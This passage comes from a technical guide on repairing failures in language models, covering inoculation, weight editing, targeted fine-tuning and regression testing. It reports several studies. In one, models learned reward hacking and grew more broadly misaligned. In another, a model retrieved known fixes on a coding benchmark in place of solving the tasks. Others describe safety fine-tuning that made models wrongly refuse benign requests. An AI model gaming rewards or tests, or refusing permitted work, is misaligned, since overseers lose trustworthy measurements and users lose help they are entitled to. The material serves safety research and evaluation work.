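The first two rows show that the loopholes were a cause, because closing them prevented the wider misalignment. Across checkpoints, misalignment also rose as hacking took hold, and it didn't rise in runs that never learned to hack. The third row shows that hacking wasn't sufficient by itself, because changing only the prompt, with the same tasks and reward, also prevented the misalignment. The cause was therefore rewarding the hack in a context that didn't permit it, and changing either the rewarding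 of the hack or the context prevented the wider failure. Measuring only how often the models hacked would not have revealed the role of the context.

Permission to hack reduced misalignment when it was given as an instruction during the stage that rewarded hacking, but not when it was taught as an opinion in an earlier stage. For the last row of the table, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 made-up articles presenting hacking as useful to developers, then applied reinforcement learning. The model spoke well of hacking, even under hostile questioning, but became more misaligned than the ordinary hackers. The articles had made it somewhat more misaligned before it learned to hack, though the researchers found a strong further rise during reinforcement learning. This result complicates a natural reading of the table, that a model which cheats against its instructions learns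 to be the sort of model that does bad things, while a model with permission learns only to cheat.

The benefit of inoculation may not carry over to other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute reproduced the experiment with the open OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS families in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Models that were given hints about the loopholes learned to hack under most settings, but their misalignment varied. The four most misaligned of these runs had average misalignment rates between 4.0% and 6.4% across the tests. Inoculation had no clear benefit, and the highest rates on two of the tests came from models trained with inoculation prompts. This is weak evidence against the method, because they ran each prompt only once, on a 7-billion-parameter model, in a setting that produced little misalignment to prevent.

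Dubiński and colleagues raise a more serious doubt. In their supervised fine-tuning experiments, inoculated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if the new prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. The models had evidently learned to associate some of the misbehaviour with that kind of prompt. Training on the model's own outputs, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Those conditions are closer to reinforcement learning, but nobody has yet shown how much of the problem remains there. Anthropic also reports that inoculation sometimes became less effective with more passes through the training data. A team that uses inoculation should therefore test both early and later checkpoints, and include prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt.

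## Choosing a repair, from prompt changes to targeted fine-tuning

An engineer who has found a likely cause still has to decide where to intervene. Correcting the data or reward that taught the behaviour takes the longest, and users may run into the failure every day until it is done. The table lists six kinds of repair, starting with the one that acts latest, after the model has written its answer. The times are rough estimates for a team that can train its own model.

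| Repair | Time | Main cost | What stays in the weights | Usual side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Hours | A check on every answer | The whole disposition | Blocks some good answers, misses rewordings |
| Prompt instruction | Hours, plus testing | Longer prompts | The whole disposition | Alters unrelated behaviour |
| Rollback | Minutes to hours | Loss of the update's improvements | Whatever the older version had learned | Brings back faults the update had fixed |
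| Weight edit | Seconds to minutes per fact | Checking related facts | Much of what followed from the old fact | Damages other knowledge as edits add up |
| Targeted fine-tuning | Days | Writing examples, testing | Possibly the disposition, under untested triggers | Over-correction, forgetting |
| Corrected data or reward, with retraining | Weeks | Computing power, repeating later stages | Least, unless another stage also taught it | Unrelated changes in behaviour |

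A filter or a prompt instruction is often the right choice, even though it treats only the symptom. It can protect users while engineers look for the cause, and OpenAI used a prompt instruction this way the day before it began restoring the older GPT-4o. A prompt also suits a rule that changes often, because an employee can update it without retraining the model. Ordinary software can enforce some rules better than any training. If the furniture shop's assistant can pay refunds only through a program that checks each one against the written policy, it can't pay a refund that the policy forbids, though it may still promise one under pressure.

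A symptomatic repair, such as a filter, is a poor choice when a single missed failure would do serious harm, or when other products use the same weights without the filter. Engineers who rely on a filter should keep measuring the failure rate with it switched off, since users will face that rate if somebody removes it.

### Editing a single fact

Weight editing calculates a change to the weights directly, usually to replace one fact with another. The best-known method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It treats a layer's weight matrix *W* as a memory that turns keys into values. Suppose someone wants the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The key *k* is the vector that reaches the layer at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". ROME searches for a value *v′* that would make the model answer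 "Rome". It then adds a matrix Δ to *W*, chosen so that (*W* + Δ)*k* ≈ *v′* (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, 2024). Δ has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

To choose a layer, Meng and colleagues traced which internal states determined the model's answer. The tracing pointed to the middle layers, and edits also worked best there, which they took as evidence that those layers store facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that where tracing located a fact did not predict where editing worked. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer held the fact.

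An edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, the model should also answer that a customer can't return a sofa bought 20 days ago. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this after long sequences of edits. The table gives scores out of 100 for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model.

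| Method | Edited facts | Same facts, reworded | Implied facts | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 3 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46 | 35 | 7.6 | 8 |
| Retrieval | 90 | 90 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

AlphaEdit, a newer editing method, got nearly half of the new facts into the model but barely improved its answers about their implications. ROME ruined the model, although after a single edit the model had scored 36 on the edited fact and 18 on its implications. The retrieval method stores the new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. Each answer takes longer, but retrieval is clearly the better repair for facts that change.

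*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) had already found something similar. In sequences of up to 1,000 edits, one fine-tuning baseline got 40.5% of the new facts right on average, while the other methods averaged only 9.3%. Ren and colleagues hypothesize that the model's activations vary very little in some directions, so even a small edit can overwhelm the normal signal there. Even so, AlphaEdit left mathematical reasoning almost intact after 100 edits.

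### Targeted fine-tuning, step by step

Most unwanted behaviours are dispositions, such as giving in under pressure, rather than single facts. The usual repair for a disposition is targeted fine-tuning, a short round of training on examples chosen to correct one failure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives two full recipes for correcting one such failure, one from an experienced human researcher and one from an AI agent. In this case, Google's small model Gemma-2-2B correctly named the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but gave a false answer if the prompt offered a tip for agreeing or had already stated that the capital was Sydney.

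The work starts with corrective examples, which pair a prompt that triggers the failure with the right answer. In the human recipe, the model answers about 1,000 science questions several times in neutral wording, and the engineer keeps the facts it reliably gets right. The engineer then adds pressure to those questions to make the training prompts, and uses the model's own honest answers as the targets. The recipe cites earlier work in which training a model on targets it had not written damaged its other abilities. It also favours prompts on which the model gave in to the pressure, because the model has little to learn from the rest.

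The next step is to add contrast cases, in which the old behaviour was right. A model that sees only examples of resisting pressure may learn to contradict everyone. For every four pressured prompts, the human recipe adds about one control in which the pressure pushes towards the truth. The agent's recipe uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so the model has to correct "Sydney" but carry on from "Canberra". The furniture shop would need examples of furious customers who do qualify for a refund under the policy.

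The engineer then mixes in general data to keep the rest of the model's behaviour from changing. In the human recipe, about 30% of the training tokens are the model's own answers to neutral questions and everyday requests.

Several settings limit the size of the update. Both recipes train a LoRA on the attention layers alone, which are the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens. They make one or two passes over 1,000 to 2,600 examples, at a modest learning rate (the setting that controls how far the weights move at each step). If the trained model still does worse on other tasks, the engineer can shrink the finished update and test again:

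θ = θ_old + *s*(θ_new − θ_old), with *s* between 0 and 1.

Finally, the engineer chooses when to stop training by testing saved checkpoints on prompts that were not in the training data. The human recipe takes the checkpoint with the lowest failure rate on the type of pressure it handles worst, provided that the model hasn't become vaguer or begun to "correct" true statements. Its author expected this choice to matter more than any training setting. The best of several checkpoints tends to have scored well partly by luck, so the engineer should measure the final failure rate on a new set of prompts.

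The agent's recipe closed 82% of the gap between the model's original honesty scores and perfect ones. Anthropic reports that six human proposals for this failure closed 20% on average, but the agent, unlike the humans, could test and revise its ideas. The two recipes differ in too many ways to tell which ingredient helped.

### A refusal repair that overshoots

Contrast cases matter most when the repair teaches a model to refuse. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that other developers had altered to answer almost anything. The training data paired harmful requests, such as how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents, with refusals. The researchers also removed the harmful parts from such requests, leaving, for example, a question about opening the cabinet legally. The model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions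 before the repair and all of them after training on refusals alone.

The standard remedy is to mix in benign examples with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 248 they built from the harmless versions. In the table below, the first results column is an average over three sets of harmful requests, and the second is an average over five sets of benign ones.

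| Benign examples | Harmful requests answered | Benign requests refused | School maths problems refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 83.4% | 6.5% | 0% |
| 22,000 general | 0.5% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| 248 matched | 4.4% | 28.5% | 1.0% |

With the general examples, the repair nearly eliminated harmful answers but made the model useless. The matched examples worked far better with about a ninetieth of the data. The paper states that they brought refusals below the original level, but its results show refusals at more than four times that level.

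To choose between the two repairs, a team has to decide how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. Call this number *c*, and let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful. Compared with the matched examples, the general ones prevent 3.9 more harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and cause 61 more refusals per 100 benign ones. They are the better choice only if

*c* × *h* × 3.9 > (1 − *h*) × 61.

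If 1 request in 100 is harmful, *c* would have to be above about 1,500. By the same calculation, the matched repair is better than no repair once *c* is above 28. Several of the benign test sets contain requests that only look dangerous, so a team should use refusal rates from its own traffic in the formula.

Stopping safety fine-tuning sooner may not prevent wrongful refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes fine-tuning that blocked over 90% of harmful prompts in two models but also made them refuse over 20% of prompts that only seemed toxic. These wrongful refusals appeared early in training. Intervening at run time can also make a model less helpful on benign prompts. In *OPIUM* (2026), adding a "refusal" vector to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B cut harmful compliance from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full answers to benign prompts fell from 56.3% to 38.4%. The paper's own method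 raised full answers to 61.3%, but harmful compliance went back up to 27.5%.

Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", but the presence or absence of these phrases is weak evidence of whether an answer is harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that models often comply with a risky request in a harmless way. For one small Llama model, the rates of compliance and harmful content often moved in opposite directions during fine-tuning. An engineer therefore needs to score harmful content directly and to count refusals on benign prompts that contain alarming words. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) names XSTest and OR-Bench as tests for such refusals.

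### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities unrelated to the repair. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier studies that found losses of about 2% to 10% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach show that the learning rate accounts for much of the damage. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and tracked nine older abilities, including coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. A lower learning rate and smaller batches of training examples reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points, but also reduced the loss on the older abilities by 9.27 points.

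An engineer who chooses settings only by their results on the new task can easily miss a loss in older abilities. On a chemistry task, the settings with the largest gain improved the score by 36.8 points but lowered the score on older abilities by 8.5. Joshi and colleagues instead chose the settings for which gain minus loss was largest, with a gain of 34.6 points and a loss of 1.4. An engineer could also set a maximum acceptable loss in advance and choose the settings with the largest gain within that limit.

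Neither rule requires a huge search. The suggested method starts with the smallest batch size and bisects the list of learning rates, moving to a lower rate whenever older abilities have dropped by more than 2 points. It took four training runs instead of 21, found the best settings on two tasks, and came within 2.7 points of the best result on the third. Three of the nine ability tests were enough to choose the same settings as all nine.

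Some of those tests have to make the model write its own answers, because most of the loss was in coding, mathematics, following instructions and safety, while scores on multiple-choice tests held fairly steady. Measures that don't require testing the older abilities, such as how far the weights had moved, did not usefully predict the loss.

The result complicates a popular explanation of forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) argues that models forget less when they train on their own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, than when they imitate examples from elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues found that on two of three tasks, well-tuned imitation did about as well as a method based on the model's own outputs. But on the third, bar exam questions, imitation lost 9.9 points to forgetting, while the other method lost 5.4 and gained more on the exam itself. Training on the model's own outputs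 seems to help on some tasks, but it doesn't replace choosing the settings carefully.

### Blocking a trait while the model trains

If engineers know what a dataset is likely to teach, they can try to block it during training. Bhalla and colleagues tested four remedies of this kind on traits they had planted in Llama-3.1-8B. They planted the traits by rewriting SFT answers and by adding preference pairs in which only the preferred answer showed the trait. With one planted trait, the model mentioned goblins in half of its answers on a standard test suite.

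Token filtering removes words from the training signal, and was less reliable for broad traits. Reward shaping subtracts a penalty, *r′* = *r* − λ*s*, where *r* is the original reward, *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards the trait during training and stops afterwards. Because the push already produces the trait, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. Inoculation prompting achieves the same effect with an instruction. All four methods substantially reduced the planted traits.

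Planted traits are an easy case because the researchers knew what to look for and could build a detector from clean examples. They then tried the methods on formatting habits that models pick up from Ai2's Dolci data. Interventions against one habit, such as bold text, often reduced others, such as tables and emojis. Many of the detectors had evidently learned to recognise decorated text in general.

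Results were better for refusals. Across four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing wrongful ones. Raising λ increased refusals, so a team could choose its own balance between safety and general accuracy. Inoculation prompting did not consistently help here, and the researchers dropped it.

The repair hardly reduced sycophancy. The model was already very sycophantic before preference training, and a larger λ mostly returned it to that level while general accuracy fell. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to the small number of sycophantic examples in the preference data, which left little to subtract. A repair at an earlier training stage would have had more sycophancy to remove.

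### Ten measurable failures, repaired by AI agents

The two recipes for Gemma come from a larger experiment on how much of this repair work AI can do. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure:

- sycophancy
- jailbreaks
- prompt injection
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, wrote a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received its scores and tried again. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's answers, and they never saw the test questions.

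A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, (new score − old score)/(1 − old score). The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. A method that scored 80% on two benchmarks and 5% on a third would get 32% overall, compared with 55% under an ordinary average. If a method made no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its overall score was zero.

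According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't been told about. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which 28 researchers had submitted proposals, but the comparison favors the agents because each human idea got one attempt and the agents' result was the best of about 150.

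Using several benchmarks was essential. When agents worked on a single test of prompt injection, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but on two other tests of the same failure it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it. Agents that worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had an incentive to make the model refuse everything. On HarmBench, methods that failed a separate check for wrongful refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

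The choice of training method mattered more than the data, at least for sycophancy. Agents restricted to plain supervised fine-tuning closed 4.5% of the gap, even though they could construct any examples the rules allowed. Adding a loss term that pulled the model's predictions towards those of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%, and lifting all restrictions on the method raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from one search on one small model, but the results suggest that better examples may not fix every failure.

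Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases in the paper's appendix, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although Anthropic writes that the agents found these fixes "without degrading capabilities". The check for lost abilities rejected a method only if a score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chance could explain any one of these falls, but is very unlikely to explain all ten.

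In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found roughly 2,400 examples that together raised the checkpoint's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The score covered only the ten failures, so this doesn't mean that these examples can replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is more accurate because the method needs a failure that is already defined and shows up often enough to score in minutes. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers would have only a 2% chance of appearing in a benchmark of that size. The method also can't yet handle failures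 that emerge only after an agent has worked for days, because each attempt would take too long to test.

The phrase also excludes tasks on which people can't reliably tell good work from bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on such tasks could look convincing and still contain errors that neither humans nor agents notice. Even some harmless failures start out uncharacterized, such as OpenAI's goblins, which had no benchmark until someone thought to count them.

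## Building a regression suite that keeps the failure from returning

A repaired failure can return whenever someone changes the model, the system prompt, the documents the model retrieves or the surrounding software. Teams therefore keep a regression suite, a set of tests they rerun at every change to check that old failures have not returned and that nothing else has broken.

### Turning one incident into fifty tests

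Suppose a customer of the furniture shop wanted a refund for a sofa bought 60 days earlier and wrote "my lawyer will contact you". The assistant promised the refund, although the shop takes returns only within 14 days unless the item is faulty. The engineer could save this chat as a test, but a model could pass it and still promise a refund when a customer worded the threat differently. A more useful suite has five groups of tests.

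| Group | Example | The assistant passes if it | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | The recorded chat | Promises no refund | 1 |
| Paraphrases | "See you in court" | Promises no refund | 15 |
| Minimal pairs | The same chat with and without the threat | Makes the same decision in both | 10 |
| Related failures | A threat of a bad review, a demand for free delivery | Offers nothing outside the policy | 12 |
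| Correct refunds | The same threat about a sofa that arrived broken | Offers the refund | 12 |

An assistant that refused every refund would pass all 38 tests in the first four groups, so the suite needs the last group to catch it. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in its Claude app. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the team had to test both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple.

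These types of test go back to CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models from the outside. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted ideas from software testing to define three types. A minimum functionality test checks a simple case with a known answer. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as removing the threat. A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the output in a known way, such as moving the purchase date from 60 days ago to five. CheckList crosses these types with a list of abilities, such as handling negation, and an empty cell in the grid marks an untested combination. Three commercial sentiment detectors failed on 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". In a user study, people with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as people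 without it.

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, each clear enough that two experts would independently agree on whether an answer passes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen set of past failures whenever the model, prompt templates, retrieval ranking or documents change, and checking whether the outputs break rules, not whether their wording has changed. For agents, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to adapt tests that check relations between outputs, but that no framework yet handles randomness from prompts, models, tools and memory together.

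In Anthropic's guide to running such suites automatically, the team responsible for an incident writes the test for it. In the guide's example, an insurer's coding agent has an instruction file with a line telling it not to log whole responses. Somebody deletes the line to shorten the file, because other safeguards already keep fields marked as personal out of the logs. The agent then logs an unmarked field containing a customer's name and phone number, and one of the test's five checks fails.

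If the fault was in the surrounding software, the engineer can build the test from a recording. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records an agent's calls to models and tools, then replays some of them while new code handles the rest. For all six incidents in its benchmark, which used simulated model calls, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on harmless changes. A test that replays the model's old answers can't detect a change in the weights, so the shop would still need its fifty chats.

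### Negative flips

A new version can raise accuracy on 1,000 cases from 90% to 92% and still introduce negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied negative flips in image classifiers, and *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) measured them in language models.

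| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 |

The two-point gain is the difference between 7% of cases repaired and 5% broken. Since both versions answered the same cases, the engineer can use a paired test. McNemar's test ignores the cases on which the versions agree. With *b* broken cases and *c* repaired ones, its statistic, in the form used by *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), is

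χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*).

A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Here it is 19²/120, or 3.0, so chance could plausibly explain the gain. If the new version had broken 10 cases and repaired 30, the gain would still be two points, but the statistic would be 9.0, which is strong evidence of improvement. When fewer than 25 cases differ, *evalci* replaces this approximation with an exact calculation.

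McNemar's test only compares how many cases a new version breaks with how many it repairs. A version that breaks 50 cases and repairs 50 others gets a test statistic of almost zero, however serious the breakages are, so the engineer also has to read the broken cases.

Some flips come only from randomness in the answers. If every case had a 90% chance of passing on each run, about 9% of cases would pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the model. The 50 broken cases therefore mean little until the engineer runs the old version twice and counts how many cases flip. Retraining adds more flips. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that even small changes to the training setup, such as a new random seed, broke at least 1.55% of cases in two language tasks.

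*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts flips between successive versions of small open models. The table gives some of the results.

| Update | Benchmark | Accuracy gain (points) | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K, school maths | 3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (3%) |
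| Llama 3 to 3.1 | HumanEval, coding | 6.1 | 17 of 86 (20%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH, harder maths | 1.8 | 248 of 449 (55%) |

Part of the loss on MMLU-Pro is probably luck, since its questions are multiple choice, with up to ten options. If the old Qwen model guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, about 195 of its 1,245 right answers were lucky, and a new model that also guessed would miss about 175 of those. That would account for nearly half of the flips. Sheng and Lu also ran each question only once, at temperature zero.

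In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Qwen3's accuracy was 2.8 points higher overall, but it did reliably worse on 12.7% of the questions and reliably better on 15.3%. The threshold for "reliably" was lenient, since a change of two answers in ten was enough. A question that both versions get right half the time would change that much by chance in about half of all comparisons. But the median change among the questions that met the threshold was nine answers in ten, so noise can't explain most of them.

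In an update from Llama 3 to 3.1, single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these had not changed reliably by Cacioli's measure. Single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had changed reliably. Missed changes are the bigger problem for a regression suite, because a test whose pass rate has fallen from 90% to 60% will still often pass a single run.

### Two hundred tests and ten false alarms

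A team that runs 200 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect ten alarms from an unchanged model. The chance of a run with no alarms is about 1 in 28,500. Engineers who get ten false alarms with every change will soon stop investigating them. The table compares four rules for the same 200 tests.

| Rule | Expected false alarms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm whenever a test crosses its 5% threshold | 10 | Constant investigation |
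| Rerun the alarming tests on fresh samples | 0.5 | Misses more real regressions |
| Divide the 5% by 200 | 0.05 | About three times the samples for equal sensitivity |
| Pool the tests into ten groups of related cases | 0.5 | A break in a single test may go unnoticed |

Rerunning takes the least compute, because only about ten tests need it. But if one run detects a real regression 80% of the time, two runs in a row both detect it only 64% of the time. Taking more samples in the second run recovers most of that loss.

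Dividing the threshold by the number of tests is called the Bonferroni correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and raises an alarm for the first *k* tests. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied it to 166 tests, and 77 remained significant. The procedure limits the expected share of false positives among them to 5%, or about four, but can't identify which ones are false. It is therefore better for choosing leads to investigate than for deciding whether to release a model. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses a related procedure for automated searches for new model behaviours, which also produce many candidates.

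Correcting for multiple comparisons with Benjamini–Hochberg instead of Bonferroni increases sensitivity only modestly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, in simulations of pass-or-fail results, Bonferroni detected real effects 21% of the time and Benjamini–Hochberg 26%. A team that needs much more sensitivity has to collect more data.

Running each test case several times can make smaller regressions detectable without adding new cases. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that single-run scores on one benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this randomness in the answers from randomness in the choice of questions. On HumanEval's 164 questions, two typical models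 have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single answers to be significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

For a serious failure, statistical significance is the wrong standard. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a regression in an agent as a statistically significant drop in quality. Suppose the shop's old assistant paid no improper refunds in 20 runs and the new one paid one. Chance would easily explain that difference, but the shop has still seen its assistant give away money. A release rule based on severity could treat the failures differently:

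- One confirmed payment outside the policy blocks the release.
- Improper promises block it if their rate rises across a whole group of tests.
- A curt tone goes into a report for someone to review.

The strict rule also causes false alarms. If a good version makes an improper payment once in 1,000 runs, a suite with 200 such runs will block it 18% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a delay is compared with the failure. A person should at least read the transcript before the block becomes final, in case the grading was wrong.

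Requiring every test to pass is too strict for most behaviour. With 50 independent tests that each pass 99% of the time, a harmless change would fail the suite about 40% of the time. Anthropic's guide requires every test to pass in its example, though it allows a lower threshold. *CASPER* (2026) works with groups of related cases, called slices, because single cases are too noisy and an overall average hides too much. Cacioli's results support the point about averages, since Qwen3 gained in economics, physics and psychology but lost ground in law. The five groups of refund tests could serve as slices.

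### How suites decay

A suite can stop detecting failures while its scores stay high, for example because the answers have leaked. Published test questions end up in training data, and agents can find answers during the test. Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, found that in 63% of its successful solutions on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the code's version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor competes with Anthropic's coding products, but it reported a larger fall for its own model, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Anthropic's guide describes deleting the checks from the agent's working copy before each run to prevent one form of leakage.

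Teams also tune to the suite unintentionally. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a team picks the best of 20 equally good versions, the chosen version will score about 2.8 points above its true level on average. Training directly on the tests does even more damage.

The judge may change as well. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used language models to grade how relevant passages were to search queries, and updated the models without changing the prompts. On one dataset, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% under one prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. A new judge can therefore report false failures or miss real ones even when the tested model hasn't changed. A team should keep the judge's version fixed.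 Before replacing it, they should have both judges score the same stored outputs and ask people to label the cases where the judges disagree.

Some tests are wrong from the start. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found faults in the benchmark, such as a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% with those faults fixed and a less restrictive setup around it.

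To limit leaks and tuning, the shop could seal 15 of its 50 tests. Someone outside the repair team would keep them and run them only before a release. If the assistant passes 98% of the open tests but 80% of the sealed ones, and the old version did about equally well on both sets, the team has probably tuned to the open tests. Each time the team changes the model because of a sealed test result, some information about those tests leaks, so the team has to replace them occasionally.

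Templates make replacements easier to produce. Ribeiro and colleagues filled the gaps in template sentences from word lists, and the shop could combine 10 threats, 20 products and 30 purchase dates in the same way to get 6,000 messages. A program can apply the refund policy to determine whether the customer in each message should get a refund. The team should also run the old version of the model on the new items, or it may mistake harder items for a worse model.

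A regression test should pass nearly every time once the assistant is repaired, so its pass rate can't show whether the test can still catch the failure. The shop can check this by keeping the unrepaired assistant and running the suite on it. That assistant makes an improper promise in 30% of chats with a threat, so 30 such chats would all pass only about once in 44,000 tries. If they all pass, something is wrong with the suite or the judge.

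That check is easy to pass, and a relapse might be milder than the original failure. To simulate a milder relapse, the team can take outputs from a model that never fails and replace one in ten with an old output, which produces a failure rate of 3%. With thirty chats, the team would miss this relapse 40% of the time, so the shop needs more chats if it cares about relapses that small.

Anthropic ran a similar check on its automated code reviewer after the Claude Code failures. It gave the reviewer the faulty change that had made the agent forgetful, along with the relevant code. The reviewer found the error when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

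### Passing tests and causes

If the suite passes, the failure is absent or rare in the tested version on cases like those in the suite. How low a failure rate the result supports depends on the number of prompts and samples, and on whether the suite can still detect the known-bad version. A pass is not evidence about kinds of input the suite leaves out. After Anthropic's tests missed the harm done by Claude Code's word limit, the company committed to running a broad suite on each model for every change to the system prompt.

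Passing the tests also doesn't show that the shop removed the cause. The shop could block improper promises with an output filter, forbid them in the system prompt, or retrain without the 4,000 transcripts, and the assistant might pass all fifty tests in each case. Only the retraining comparison can show that the transcripts caused the improper promises.

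## Judging whether a repair reached the cause

A repaired model may pass its tests because the repair removed the cause, or because it suppressed the symptom and left a disposition that other conditions can still bring out. Suppose the furniture shop's engineers repaired two copies of its assistant. They retrained one without the 4,000 support transcripts. For the other, they kept the transcripts and added 500 examples of refusing customers who threaten to sue. Both assistants now make improper promises in 2% of chats with a legal threat, down from 30%. To tell the repairs apart, the engineers need tests whose results would differ depending on whether a repair removed the cause or only suppressed the symptom.

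### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a pass should change an engineer's mind:

new odds of removal = old odds × P(pass | cause removed) / P(pass | symptom suppressed).

Suppose a repair is equally likely to have removed the cause or only suppressed the symptom. If the model would pass a test with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, a pass multiplies the odds that the cause is gone by 1.125, which raises the probability from 50% to 53%. Rerunning prompts like those in the repair data is usually a test of this kind. If the probabilities of passing are instead 0.7 and 0.1, a pass multiplies the odds by 7 and raises the probability to about 88%, even though a repair that removed the cause would fail this test 30% of the time.

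It would take 17 independent weaker tests to move the odds as far as one stronger test, and tests built from similar prompts aren't independent. The probabilities are usually rough estimates, but writing them down before running a test is useful because it makes the engineer consider how the model would behave if the repair had only suppressed the failure.

### Seven tests

| Test | If the repair removed the cause | If it suppressed the symptom | What can mislead |
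|---|---|---|---|
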